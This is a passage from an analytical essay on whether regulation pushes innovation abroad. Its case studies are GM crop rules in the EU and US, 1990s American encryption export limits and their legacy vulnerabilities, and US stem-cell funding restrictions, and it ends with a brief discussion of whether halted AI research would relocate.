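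The United States regulates genetically modified crops under existing statutes rather than a new law, and in 1986 the White House divided the work among three agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency reviews plants that make their own pesticide, the Food and Drug Administration handles food safety, mostly through voluntary consultation, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) guards against plant pests. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the department regulates an engineered organism if a plant pest was the recipient, the source of the added DNA or the vector that carried it in, or if officials have reason to believe that the result is itself a pest.

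This trigger caught most early modified crops because developers usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants by transferring its own DNA into their cells. Developers first remove the disease-causing genes, so the finished crop is no more likely to spread tumours than any other. Camacho, Van Deynze and Chi-Ham (2014), in *Genetically engineered crops that fly under the US regulatory radar*, therefore call the American system process-based in practice, although its supporters often describe it as a review of products. Both systems used a fact about how the developer had made the plant as a proxy for harm.

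### The halt on approvals

In October 1998 the EU stopped approving new modified crops, though no law ordered it to. Approvals needed the support of national governments, and in June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, declared that they would block any more until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The halt lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, acting on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the EU had caused undue delay.

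National authorities could still permit field trials during the halt, but developers gave most of them up. Published figures for the fall range from almost 80 per cent to 87 per cent, apparently because they compare different years. A 2003 review for the Commission's Joint Research Centre found that notifications of new trials fell by 76 per cent between 1998 and 2001, which is close to the lower figure. The 87 per cent figure most likely compares the peak year, 1997, when developers filed about 260 notifications, with the low point in 2002. But 2002 is a poor end point, because the new directive replaced the old one that October and applicants had reason to wait.

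American developers were meanwhile running about a thousand trials a year, with no comparable fall, so a worldwide loss of interest cannot explain the European decline. The Joint Research Centre also surveyed companies and laboratories for its review. Of the private firms that replied, 61 per cent had cancelled research on modified organisms in the previous four years, citing unclear legal requirements and an uncertain market. A company runs a field trial to prepare a product for sale, so it has little reason to pay for one if it cannot expect to sell the seed.

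Cultivation in the EU barely recovered after 2004. EU farmers may now grow only one modified crop, MON 810, a Bt maize approved in 1998. They planted roughly 50,000 hectares of it in 2023, nearly all in Spain, compared with about 75 million hectares of modified crops in the United States. Since 2015 national governments in the EU have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so for all or part of their territory.

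European livestock farmers nevertheless depend on modified crops. The EU imports more than 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soya meal a year, largely from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where almost all soya is herbicide-tolerant. The EU has approved dozens of modified crops for import as food or feed. Shops must label food made from a modified crop, but not meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate one. For soya the outcome is closest to *moved abroad*, although Europeans still consume the crop indirectly.

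### Regulators, shoppers or vandals?

Consumers might have kept modified crops out of Europe even without a halt. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans. Sales collapsed after a public controversy over food safety began in August 1998, and by the end of 1999 most British supermarkets had removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, although no regulator had told them to.

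Buyers have also helped stop modified crops in the United States, where the rules are permissive. Monsanto, then the leading developer of modified seeds, began selling American farmers an insect-resistant potato in 1995. It withdrew the crop in 2001 after large buyers, including McDonald's, rejected it. In 2004 the company also shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat, partly because American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

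But this explanation is much weaker for animal feed, where shoppers see no label. Romania is the clearest test. Its farmers planted more than 100,000 hectares of herbicide-tolerant soya in 2006, most of the country's soya crop. They had to stop when Romania joined the EU in January 2007, because the EU had approved that soya for import but not for cultivation. French farmers grew about 22,000 hectares of MON 810 in 2007 and none in 2008, after the government banned it. Farmers in both countries had found buyers until the law changed.

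Activists also destroyed field trials. The biologist Marcel Kuntz counted about 80 attacks on publicly funded experiments in Europe, including a French trial of virus-resistant vines that protesters uprooted in 2010 after an earlier attack in 2009. The EU requires authorities to publish trial locations, which made the attacks easier. Vandalism probably affected universities and public institutes most, because they cannot easily move their trials to the United States. It is less likely to explain the general collapse around 2000, because large companies could afford fences and guards when they expected a market.

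Retailers would probably have kept most modified foods off European shelves for years under any law, whereas the approval system and national bans kept modified feed crops out of European fields. Retailers' resistance and the legal restrictions also reinforced each other, since governments blocked approvals partly because voters disliked the crops.

### What BASF moved in 2012

In January 2012 the chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. The move only partly supports the claim, often made by commentators, that Europe lost an industry to regulation.

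BASF stopped developing products meant only for European farmers, including potatoes with altered starch and potatoes resistant to late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine. It closed smaller sites at Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden and cut about 140 European positions. It moved only part of its research to America. It planned to strengthen its laboratories in Ghent and Berlin, which became its main research sites alongside Raleigh. European scientists would keep working on crops for farmers in the Americas and Asia.

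BASF explained its decision by saying that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology, so investing in products for that market alone made no business sense. It did not single out the approval rules, although its starch potato had waited more than a decade before the Commission approved it in 2010. Farmers then planted very little of it. The potato's history fits both lack of demand and regulation as explanations, so BASF's decision is good evidence that development follows the market but weak evidence that regulation alone drove it away.

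Other companies made similar choices. Syngenta, a Swiss firm, announced in 2004 that it would concentrate its modified-crop work in North Carolina instead of England, and Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new crops in the EU in 2013.

### The same trait by an exempt method

Herbicide tolerance reached European fields by another route. Two families of herbicide, the imidazolinones and the sulfonylureas, kill plants by blocking ALS, an enzyme plants need to make certain amino acids. Changing a single letter of the plant's DNA can alter the enzyme so that the herbicide no longer binds to it. Breeders can therefore produce tolerant plants without adding a foreign gene, by creating random mutations, spraying the plants with the herbicide and keeping the survivors.

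A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a chemical treatment changes one DNA letter in 300,000, and one particular change gives tolerance. Among a million treated plants, about three will have it, and the herbicide kills the rest. Oilseed rape has roughly 1.1 billion letters of DNA, so each survivor also carries about 3,700 other random changes. Breeders remove most of these by crossing the plant repeatedly with an established variety, usually without identifying them.

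BASF has sold herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape in Europe since about 2012, under the brand name Clearfield and for use with its own herbicides. The law did not treat these crops as genetically modified, and BASF was selling them while it withdrew modified crops from Europe.

Sugar beet allows a closer comparison because one firm served both markets. The German breeder KWS worked with Monsanto on a transgenic beet that tolerates the herbicide glyphosate, and American farmers now grow it on nearly all their beet land. For Europe, KWS worked with Bayer on a beet that tolerates ALS herbicides. They grew beet cells in the presence of an ALS herbicide and selected those with a spontaneous mutation that let them tolerate it. European farmers have grown this beet since about 2018.

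Breeders could not produce insect resistance the same way, because random mutation will not give maize a working copy of a bacterial (Bt) toxin gene. The EU rule therefore redirected herbicide tolerance, which did not require genetic modification, but almost halted insect resistance, apart from the one maize approved before the halt.

The redirection did little for the environment. Weeds evolve resistance to ALS herbicides especially quickly, and the method used to breed the crop makes no difference to the weeds or the neighbours. An EU rule written to control the risks of modified plants therefore did not cover one of the best-documented risks of herbicide-tolerant plants.

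### Designing around the American trigger

American developers who are unsure whether a plant falls under the USDA's rules can ask the department. Camacho and colleagues examined all 26 public inquiries made between 1994 and 2012, 21 of which had been sent since September 2009. In 2012, for the first time, the department placed more products outside its rules than it released after a full review.

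Nine of the 26 concerned plants that developers had modified with a *gene gun*, which shoots DNA-coated particles into cells, instead of *Agrobacterium*. Four more concerned *null segregants*, offspring that did not inherit the added gene from their modified parent. The department decided that all 13 were outside its rules.

Wageningen University in the Netherlands made an apple that resists scab, a fungal disease, using only genes from plants that can breed with apples. The University of Florida made a grape with more pigment, using only grape genes. The department regulated the apple because its developers had used *Agrobacterium* to insert the genes. It did not regulate the grape because its developers had used a gene gun.

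Camacho and colleagues suspect that small developers adopted such methods deliberately to avoid the cost of review. Their use of the gene gun does not prove this by itself. Eight of the nine plants modified with it were grasses, which are harder to modify with *Agrobacterium* because it does not naturally infect them. But the developers also had to avoid the standard genetic "switches", many of which come from plant viruses or *Agrobacterium*, and they would have had little reason to do that if they had no interest in the rule.

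The lawn-care company Scotts had a particularly strong incentive to avoid pest DNA. It had worked with Monsanto to develop a creeping bentgrass for golf courses that tolerated glyphosate. The grass contained DNA from *Agrobacterium*, a plant pest, so it needed permission. In 2003 pollen from a trial in Oregon travelled some 13 miles, and the grass became established outside the trial area. The government fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007. Scotts then used a gene gun to make a Kentucky bluegrass that tolerated the same herbicide but contained no pest DNA, and the department said its rules did not cover the plant. Michael Hansen of the advocacy group Consumers Union called this a "technical loophole" in a newspaper article reposted by the Cornucopia Institute as *By 'Editing' Plant Genes, Companies Avoid Regulation* (2015). He said such a grass could have "all sorts of ecological impact" without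 anyone having to check.

He was right about the rule. But bluegrass also spreads by wind-borne pollen, so the new plant shared the property that had caused trouble in Oregon, which was herbicide tolerance in a spreading grass. The redesign removed the regulated attribute but left the hazard in place, much as the two 99-kilowatt motors did in the first section's example.

### Who can afford approval

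Approval costs are largely fixed, so they weigh most on crops that farmers plant on little land. A 2011 survey for CropLife International, the industry's trade association, put the average cost of bringing a new modified trait to market at $136 million over 13 years. About $35 million of this went to regulatory tests and registration in several countries. The surveyed companies had an interest in making regulation look expensive, but their figures show the scale of the costs.

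To recover $35 million over ten years, a developer would need $1 per hectare per year if farmers planted the trait on 3.5 million hectares, about a tenth of American maize, but $700 if the trait were in one apple variety grown on 5,000 hectares. Crossing the trait into another apple variety would lose the qualities that make that variety worth selling, so the developer may have to modify the next variety separately and pay for more tests.

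This helps explain why maize, soya, cotton and oilseed rape account for almost all the land under modified crops, and why a few multinational companies own most of the traits. Besides regulation, patents and the profit from selling a herbicide with a matching seed favoured large firms, and consumers resisted modified fruit and vegetables more than animal feed. Public researchers occasionally succeeded. A virus-resistant papaya from Cornell University and the University of Hawaii reached farmers in 1998 and rescued Hawaii's papaya industry.

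In *A risk-based approach to the regulation of genetically engineered organisms*, Conko, Kershen and colleagues (2016) argue that regulators everywhere fail to match their scrutiny to risk, and that the rules keep out useful plants with small markets while adding little safety. Conko worked for a think tank that campaigns against regulation, but Camacho and colleagues, from a public university, also conclude that the American system reviews familiar crops too heavily and some new ones not at all. They note that the large companies had produced little beyond herbicide tolerance and pest resistance.

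### The case against the crops

Opponents of modified crops can object on grounds other than food safety. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by America's main scientific advisory body, found no substantiated evidence that modified foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But it also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major agricultural problem and that national data showed no clear sign that modified crops had made yields grow faster.

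The stronger objections concern harm to people who neither sold nor bought the seed. As weeds evolved resistance to glyphosate, companies introduced soya that tolerated an older herbicide, dicamba, which can drift onto neighbouring fields. In 2017, the first year of widespread legal spraying over this soya, dicamba damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soya. Farmers at risk could protect their crops by buying the tolerant seed, which rewarded the company whose product had created the danger.

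Contamination is another such cost. In August 2006 the American government announced that traces of an unapproved, experimental herbicide-tolerant rice had entered the commercial crop. The EU and Japan restricted imports, and prices fell. In 2011 Bayer, which owned the rice, agreed to pay up to $750 million to farmers who had never knowingly planted it. The farmers lost money because foreign buyers refused the rice, not because it made anyone ill.

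Critics also object to patented seed that farmers may not save and to the power this gives a handful of companies. They argue that people are entitled to know how their food was bred and to avoid it if they wish, even if it is safe.

These objections support restrictions on particular traits, drifting herbicides or market power better than they support regulating crops by breeding technique. Herbicide-tolerant crops lead to resistant weeds however they were bred, and companies can patent some conventionally bred plants too. The best argument for regulating the technique is that officials cannot predict every hazard of a new method, so they should check each product until they have enough experience. That argument was strong in 1990, but it weakens with each decade of experience.

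### Gene editing and the EU's new line

Gene editing made the old European line much harder to defend. A tool such as CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair of the cut can delete or alter a few letters. Breeders can therefore make the single change that gives tolerance to ALS herbicides without causing thousands of others.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the mutation-breeding exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since the 2001 directive. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and other groups had brought the case because they wanted the law to cover herbicide-tolerant varieties. The ruling required full authorisation for a plant with one deliberate change, although plants with thousands of random changes remained exempt.

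The ruling was also difficult to enforce. European reference laboratories reported in 2023 that no analysis can distinguish a conventionally bred plant from an edited one with identical DNA. For such plants, the EU's proxy could not be measured the way an aircraft's speed can.

The Commission proposed a reform in July 2023, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 17 June 2026. The resulting *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose developers changed existing DNA at chosen places or added DNA from the *breeders' gene pool*, meaning DNA that conventional breeders could also have brought in. Transgenic plants stay under the old law.

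The regulation treats a plant as equivalent to a conventional one, and puts it in *category 1*, if it meets these conditions:

- Each targeted substitution or insertion involves at most 20 DNA letters. Deletions may be of any length.
- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three such changes, not counting those in its non-coding stretches.
- Longer insertions come from the breeders' gene pool and do not break up one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists in that pool.
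- The plant has no more than 20 changes for each copy of its basic chromosome set.
- The developer did not intend the changes to give herbicide tolerance or to produce a known insecticidal substance.

Before a developer can plant or sell a plant in the EU, an authority must confirm that it qualifies. The law on GMOs then no longer applies to it. Sellers must label the seed but not the food, and organic farmers may not use the seed. All other edited plants fall into *category 2*. They still need authorisation and labelling, and national governments may still ban their cultivation, but the risk assessment is more flexible.

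The numerical limits have drawn criticism from both sides. Seed World's *EU NGT Regulation*, an article in the seed industry's trade press, warns that the 20-letter limit may leave the easier route rather narrow. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of modified crops, points out that counting by chromosome set allows 120 changes in wheat, which has six sets. Both criticisms have some force, because the limits are based on what nature and ordinary breeding can do, not on danger. An insertion of 21 new letters is no more hazardous in itself than one of 20, and a single changed letter can give herbicide tolerance. Developers now have a reason to design changes that fall just within the limits, though in this case the legislators wanted smaller changes.

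The reform only partly shifts regulation towards judging plants by their final genetics instead of how breeders made them, although EUbusiness, a news site, describes it as such a shift. The regulation's preamble acknowledges that herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds or increase spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the regulation excludes herbicide tolerance from category 1 only for edited plants and leaves mutation-bred ones exempt. According to the Council of the EU's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026), the Council accepted the Parliament's position on this exclusion, while the Parliament gave up its demand for labels on category 1 products throughout the food chain.

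| How the developer made the plant | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | USDA's plant-pest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation, herbicide tolerance | Exempt | Exempt | Not covered |
| Small targeted edit, drought tolerance | Full GMO rules | Category 1 | Usually outside; some insertions reviewed case by case |
| Small targeted edit, herbicide tolerance | Full GMO rules | Category 2 | As above |
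| Foreign gene, inserted with *Agrobacterium* | Full GMO rules | Full GMO rules | Covered |
| Foreign gene, gene gun, no pest DNA | Full GMO rules | Full GMO rules | Usually outside |

A European breeder who wants herbicide tolerance will therefore probably keep using random mutation, since it can produce the same DNA without the paperwork. The regulation requires the Commission to monitor the effects of the exclusion, so evidence on this should eventually appear.

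Opponents of the final text accused the Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders, in a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). Without a label on food, shoppers who reject gene editing will mostly have to buy organic products to avoid it. Small breeders also fear that patents on edited plants will block access to breeding material. To address this, the regulation provides for a public database of patents and a voluntary code of conduct for patent owners, and leaves stronger measures for later.

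The new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but do not apply until 17 July 2028, and the European Commission still has to adopt the detailed requirements for verifying category 1 plants. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO rules. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route. England's 2025 regulations already treat "precision bred" plants much as the EU will treat category 1, according to the British environment ministry's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (Defra, 2026). Scottish and Welsh shops may sell these plants, but farmers there may not grow them.

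In the United States, the USDA adopted a rule in 2020 that based regulation on a plant's properties instead of the method used to make it. A federal court struck the rule down in December 2024 because the department had broken administrative law in issuing it. The ruling restored the earlier plant-pest trigger. In May 2026 the department said that decades of reviews had revealed no materially different set of risks in engineered plants, and asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing them from conventional ones.

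## Moving abroad: encryption and stem-cell research

When BASF stopped developing genetically modified crops for European farmers, it moved a headquarters to North Carolina but kept large laboratories in Ghent and Berlin. Partial moves are common because some parts of a business are easier to move than others. A firm thinking of leaving has to consider what its equipment would cost to replace, whether its staff would move, whether it could still sell to customers at home, and whether the new country is likely to adopt the same rule.

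Economists have studied when restrictions move an activity abroad mostly by looking at pollution rules, which could push dirty industries into countries with laxer ones. In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that strict environmental rules had small but measurable effects on trade, jobs and the location of plants, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. American manufacturers spend less than 1 per cent of their sales on pollution control on average, which is rarely enough to justify moving a factory. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier found that the industries that spend most on it tend to be the hardest to move.

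Some recycling of car batteries did move abroad. The United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009 and Mexico did not. Dealers could easily truck old batteries over the border, and exports to Mexico rose steeply. The American rule moved part of the harm to Mexico, where Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that mothers living close to recycling plants then had more underweight babies.

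Writing software takes far less equipment than smelting lead, so encryption should have moved more readily than almost anything else.

### Why the length of a key matters

Encryption software scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a secret number, the *key*. Someone who intercepts the message can try one key after another until the text makes sense. A key of *n* bits (binary digits) has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, and the interceptor has to try half of them on average, so each extra bit doubles the work.

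In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took 56 hours to break a message encrypted with a 56-bit key. The group's purpose-built computer cost less than $250,000 and tested 92 billion keys a second, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. The table applies that speed to other key lengths.

| Key length | Average number of guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
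| 40 bits | 550 billion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 36 million billion | 4.5 days |
| 128 bits | 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 59 billion billion years |

Faster computers hardly change the last row. If computing power doubles every 18 months, each doubling lets a machine search keys one bit longer in the same time. A 128-bit key would therefore take 132 years to become as easy to find as a 40-bit key was in 1998.

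Forty bits gave little protection even before then. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated that a $400 circuit board could find a 40-bit key in about five hours, at a cost of eight cents per key. Two French graduate students had already broken the Netscape web browser's 40-bit encryption in a few days using idle computers at their school. Blaze and his colleagues recommended keys of at least 90 bits for new systems.

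Encrypting with 128 bits takes hardly more computing than encrypting with 40, so a software company could shorten its keys with almost no engineering work. But a bank would then lose the security it was paying for. Key length was therefore separable from the rest of the product only for customers who never looked at it.

### An export limit that favoured foreign firms

For decades, the American government treated strong encryption as a munition to keep it from foreign adversaries and criminals. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the policy in the 1990s. The State Department generally limited exports of commercial software to 40-bit keys, with exceptions for uses such as banking. From late 1996, a company could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop, within two years, a *key recovery* system that would let the authorities obtain users' keys.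 The government dropped that condition in 1998.

Americans could use encryption of any strength at home and buy it from abroad. A German firm could therefore sell strong encryption to Americans and, subject to German rules, to most of the world, while an American firm could sell the same product freely only at home. An ordinary sales ban closes the home market to a firm wherever it is based, but an export limit leaves that market open to firms that move abroad, which makes moving much more attractive.

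Other countries only partly copied the rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls among 33 states, exempted mass-market encryption software until December 1998. Its members then agreed to review exports of such software with keys longer than 64 bits, but each government applied its own rules. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) found that few countries strongly controlled domestic use of encryption and that international policy was becoming less strict.

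Borders did little to contain the code itself. In 1997 volunteers in Europe obtained the source code of PGP, an American email encryption program, in printed books, which were legal to export. They scanned the pages and released a working international version.

### What the product surveys can show

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. Germany's total rose from 76 to 104. An industry coalition that campaigned against the export limits paid for part of the survey.

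The survey also describes Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, as an example of the business American companies were losing. German banks could not get strong encryption in the Netscape and Microsoft browsers, so Brokat sold it to them. It soon had half the European market for internet banking software, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The export limit had given a foreign competitor its first customers in a business much larger than encryption. Brokat became insolvent in 2001.

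Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products, of which 546 were foreign. They take the 1999 survey as proof that the export limits "did nothing" to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. A count of products cannot establish that, because it gives a niche program the same weight as a browser that millions of people use and does not show how many foreign products would have existed without the limits. Foreign firms made about 63 per cent of the products in the 2016 survey, more than a decade and a half after the United States had relaxed its limits, so foreign development clearly did not depend on them.

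A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and his co-authors summarise, found that American companies still dominated the world software market, but that the export limits may have discouraged them from building better security into general-purpose programs. The second finding went against the interests of both agencies, which had a stake in the policy, and it suggests that the limits did have an effect. Most people abroad kept using American software, with weaker protection than Americans could get.

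Nobody has measured how much encryption work moved because of the rule. The late 1997 count listed 963 American and 656 foreign products, so at most roughly 41 per cent of products moved, and that assumes every foreign product existed only because of the American limit. The real share was probably far lower, since Britain, Germany and Israel had their own cryptographers and customers. It is clearer that American firms lost some sales in neighbouring markets and that users abroad went several years without good default security.

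The government agreed to loosen its export controls in September 1999. Rules published on 14 January 2000 let companies export encryption of any key length to private users after a technical review, except to seven countries that the United States classed as sponsors of terrorism. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. In October 2000 it further eased controls on exports to the European Union and several other countries.

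### Weak code that outlived the rule

In the 1990s, the designers of the web's security protocol included weak "export-grade" ciphers to comply with American law, and these remained in software long after the legal reason for them had gone. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of the ciphers it supports, and the website chooses one. Many website operators left the export-grade ciphers switched on so that old browsers could still connect. The ciphers seemed harmless because modern browsers did not offer them.

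In 2015 researchers published two ways of forcing modern browsers to use them. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that the first affected more than a third of the websites with trusted security certificates. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe the second, called Logjam. It worked in these steps:

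1. An attacker who controls part of the network between the browser and the website intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it to request an export-grade method.
2. The website replies with a prime number of only 512 bits, from which the two sides are to build their key. It signs this reply, but the signature does not cover which method it chose.
3. The attacker changes the unsigned part, so that the browser takes the short number for an ordinary one.
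4. The attacker works out the key and can then read or alter everything the two sides send.

Such numbers have to be much longer than ordinary keys because mathematical shortcuts exist for breaking them. Step 4 took about a minute, after a week of preparation for each prime. One week's preparation was enough for 82 per cent of the vulnerable websites, because they used the same prime. In March 2015, 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular still accepted the export-grade method.

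A third attack followed in 2016, exploiting 40-bit ciphers in an even older protocol. It left about a third of all secure web servers vulnerable, although a programming error accounted for much of the danger. Its discoverers had no reason to think that anyone had used it before, so they documented a risk of theft rather than actual thefts. That risk extended to American users as well as to the foreigners whose messages the rule had aimed to keep readable.

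### Federal money for existing stem-cell lines

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's 200 or so cell types. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Researchers had to destroy a human embryo to create a new *line*, a stock of these cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, so few were suitable for treating patients.

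The rule restricted only federal funding, so scientists could work on new lines with private or state money if they kept that work physically separate from their federal projects. Some cut back instead. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego told the magazine The Scientist (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*) that he was "limiting" his effort because raising money and running a second laboratory took resources from other work.

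Scientists can move abroad more easily than factories can, and a few did. Roger Pedersen left the University of California for Cambridge, England, in 2001. But those who left gave up access to American grants, the largest source of research money in the world. Countries with permissive rules, such as Britain, Israel and Singapore, were spending less on stem cells than the United States did even under the limit.

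### How far American research fell

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tracked research that built on the first discoveries by counting, for each year up to 2007, the papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They classified each citing paper by the country of its main contact author. A government report of June 2001 had identified the 16 early papers as fundamental.

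For comparison, they did the same with 51 fundamental papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that was also an American-led breakthrough of 1998. Scientists seldom worked on both. As in Dugoua's study of the ozone treaty, the comparison removes changes common to both groups. Suppose American and foreign laboratories wrote equal numbers of papers in each field before 2001, and afterwards Americans wrote 90 papers on RNA interference for every 100 foreign ones, but only 45 on stem cells. American stem-cell output would then be half the level expected from the comparison field.

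On this measure, American output was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The decline in 2001 is hard to attribute to the policy itself. A paper usually takes six months to a year from the start of the project, so a decision in August could hardly have affected that year's publications. Furman and his co-authors blame the uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration froze grant applications for this research, but that also leaves little time for an effect on papers published in 2001. Only a few laboratories were working in the field, and some of the early gap may reflect foreign teams catching up.

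The figures also measure American output relative to foreign output. They therefore overstate the loss to science as a whole if the policy encouraged other governments to spend more or pushed projects abroad, like the field trials in the first section's example.

American scientists at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Private money probably explains much of the difference. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments began awarding grants only after the recovery had begun, starting with New Jersey in December 2005. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners also fell in 2001 but showed no effect afterwards, whereas papers by Americans alone fell the most.

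### Did the work leave the country?

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, used a broader count and reached a different conclusion. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and compared each country's share of them with its share of two other fields.

| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
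|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was at least as high as in the comparison fields, so Vakili and his co-authors conclude that the federal limit had no significant overall effect. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Researchers published only 42 of these papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so a severe fall in 2002 barely affects a twelve-year total. American stem-cell research most likely suffered a setback of a few years and then recovered.

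Restrictive countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, had less than half their usual share. Most of them prohibited some of the research, so scientists could not avoid the ban by using private money. This comparison is only suggestive, because Vakili and his co-authors had to put each country into one category for the whole period, and public opinion in a restrictive country may discourage scientists even without a law.

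American work on creating new lines, which the policy targeted most directly, suffered lasting damage. A 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which Vakili and his co-authors cite, found that the American share of this work was about 6 per cent lower than the country's performance in the rest of the field would predict. Less than a tenth of the papers concerned new lines, so the lasting shift was at most about 2 per cent of American output in the field. Foreign involvement was much wider, with nearly 30 per cent of American papers having a foreign co-author. Americans chose partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

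The permanent loss was somewhere between nothing and a few years of work. Assuming expected output was the same each year, the gaps that Furman and his co-authors estimated for 2001 to 2007 add up to almost three years' worth of American papers. Some of that work happened later or abroad, so the true loss was smaller. Neither study can show what treatments may have been lost because of the delay.

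### Reprogrammed adult cells

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. His group and Thomson's each did the same with human cells in 2007. Making these *induced pluripotent* cells requires no embryo, so it avoids the attribute that had caused the dispute. Supporters of the American policy cited them as evidence that it had worked.

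The dates do not support that claim. Yamanaka began looking for a way to reprogramme cells before August 2001, and he worked in Japan, under Japanese rules and with Japanese money. President Bush ordered federal support for alternatives to embryos in June 2007, ten months after the mouse result. The moral objection may still have mattered, since Yamanaka has said that he wanted to avoid using embryos, but he could hold that objection without being subject to American law. Scientists also had a medical reason to try, because cells made from a patient's own skin are less likely to provoke rejection.

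The citation data can't settle the question. Furman and his co-authors found signs that researchers could switch to adult or animal stem cells, which the limit did not affect, so they rejected those fields as their main comparison. They tracked papers that cite the early embryonic work, an approach that would largely miss a move into an unconnected line of research. Their data also end in 2007, just as the human results appeared.

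The limit may even have slowed the search for a substitute. Yamanaka chose his candidate genes largely from those known to be important in embryonic stem cells, and laboratories still needed embryonic cells to check how closely the reprogrammed ones resembled them. A government that wants a substitute therefore has to be careful about restricting the research that leads to it.

### Do innovators go where the rules are loose?

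Jeffrey Heninger expects relocation to be rare. His *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, responds to the view that only a global police state could keep AI development stopped, because the research would otherwise move to wherever it was legal. He points out that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need educated people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. If regulation destroys such a cluster, the work usually does not restart elsewhere, and countries that ignore international norms seldom attract innovators. Copying a finished technology is much easier than inventing one, so Heninger thinks governments can prevent invention more easily than they can prevent its spread.

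Heninger's best example is nuclear power. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for instance, follows a design that an American laboratory tested from 1965 to 1969. He also cites the genetic modification of human embryos. Chinese authorities arrested the one scientist known to have produced children this way. But Heninger chose his cases largely because the technology had stalled, so they cannot show how often rules fail to stop a technology.

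The pollution research partly supports him, since firms move less than critics of regulation predict. But that research is about factories, which are harder to move than ideas.

Encryption does not fit his argument well. In October 2000 the American government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard. Check Point, an Israeli company that sold strong encryption, led the world market for firewalls in 1997 with a 23 per cent share. The American cluster also survived, because companies could always sell strong products at home.

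Israel and Singapore each produced about 4 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but only 1 per cent of those on other stem cells. Israeli scientists had worked with Thomson from the start, so Israel already had expertise in the field. Vakili and his co-authors report that interviewees in China, India and Brazil told a researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

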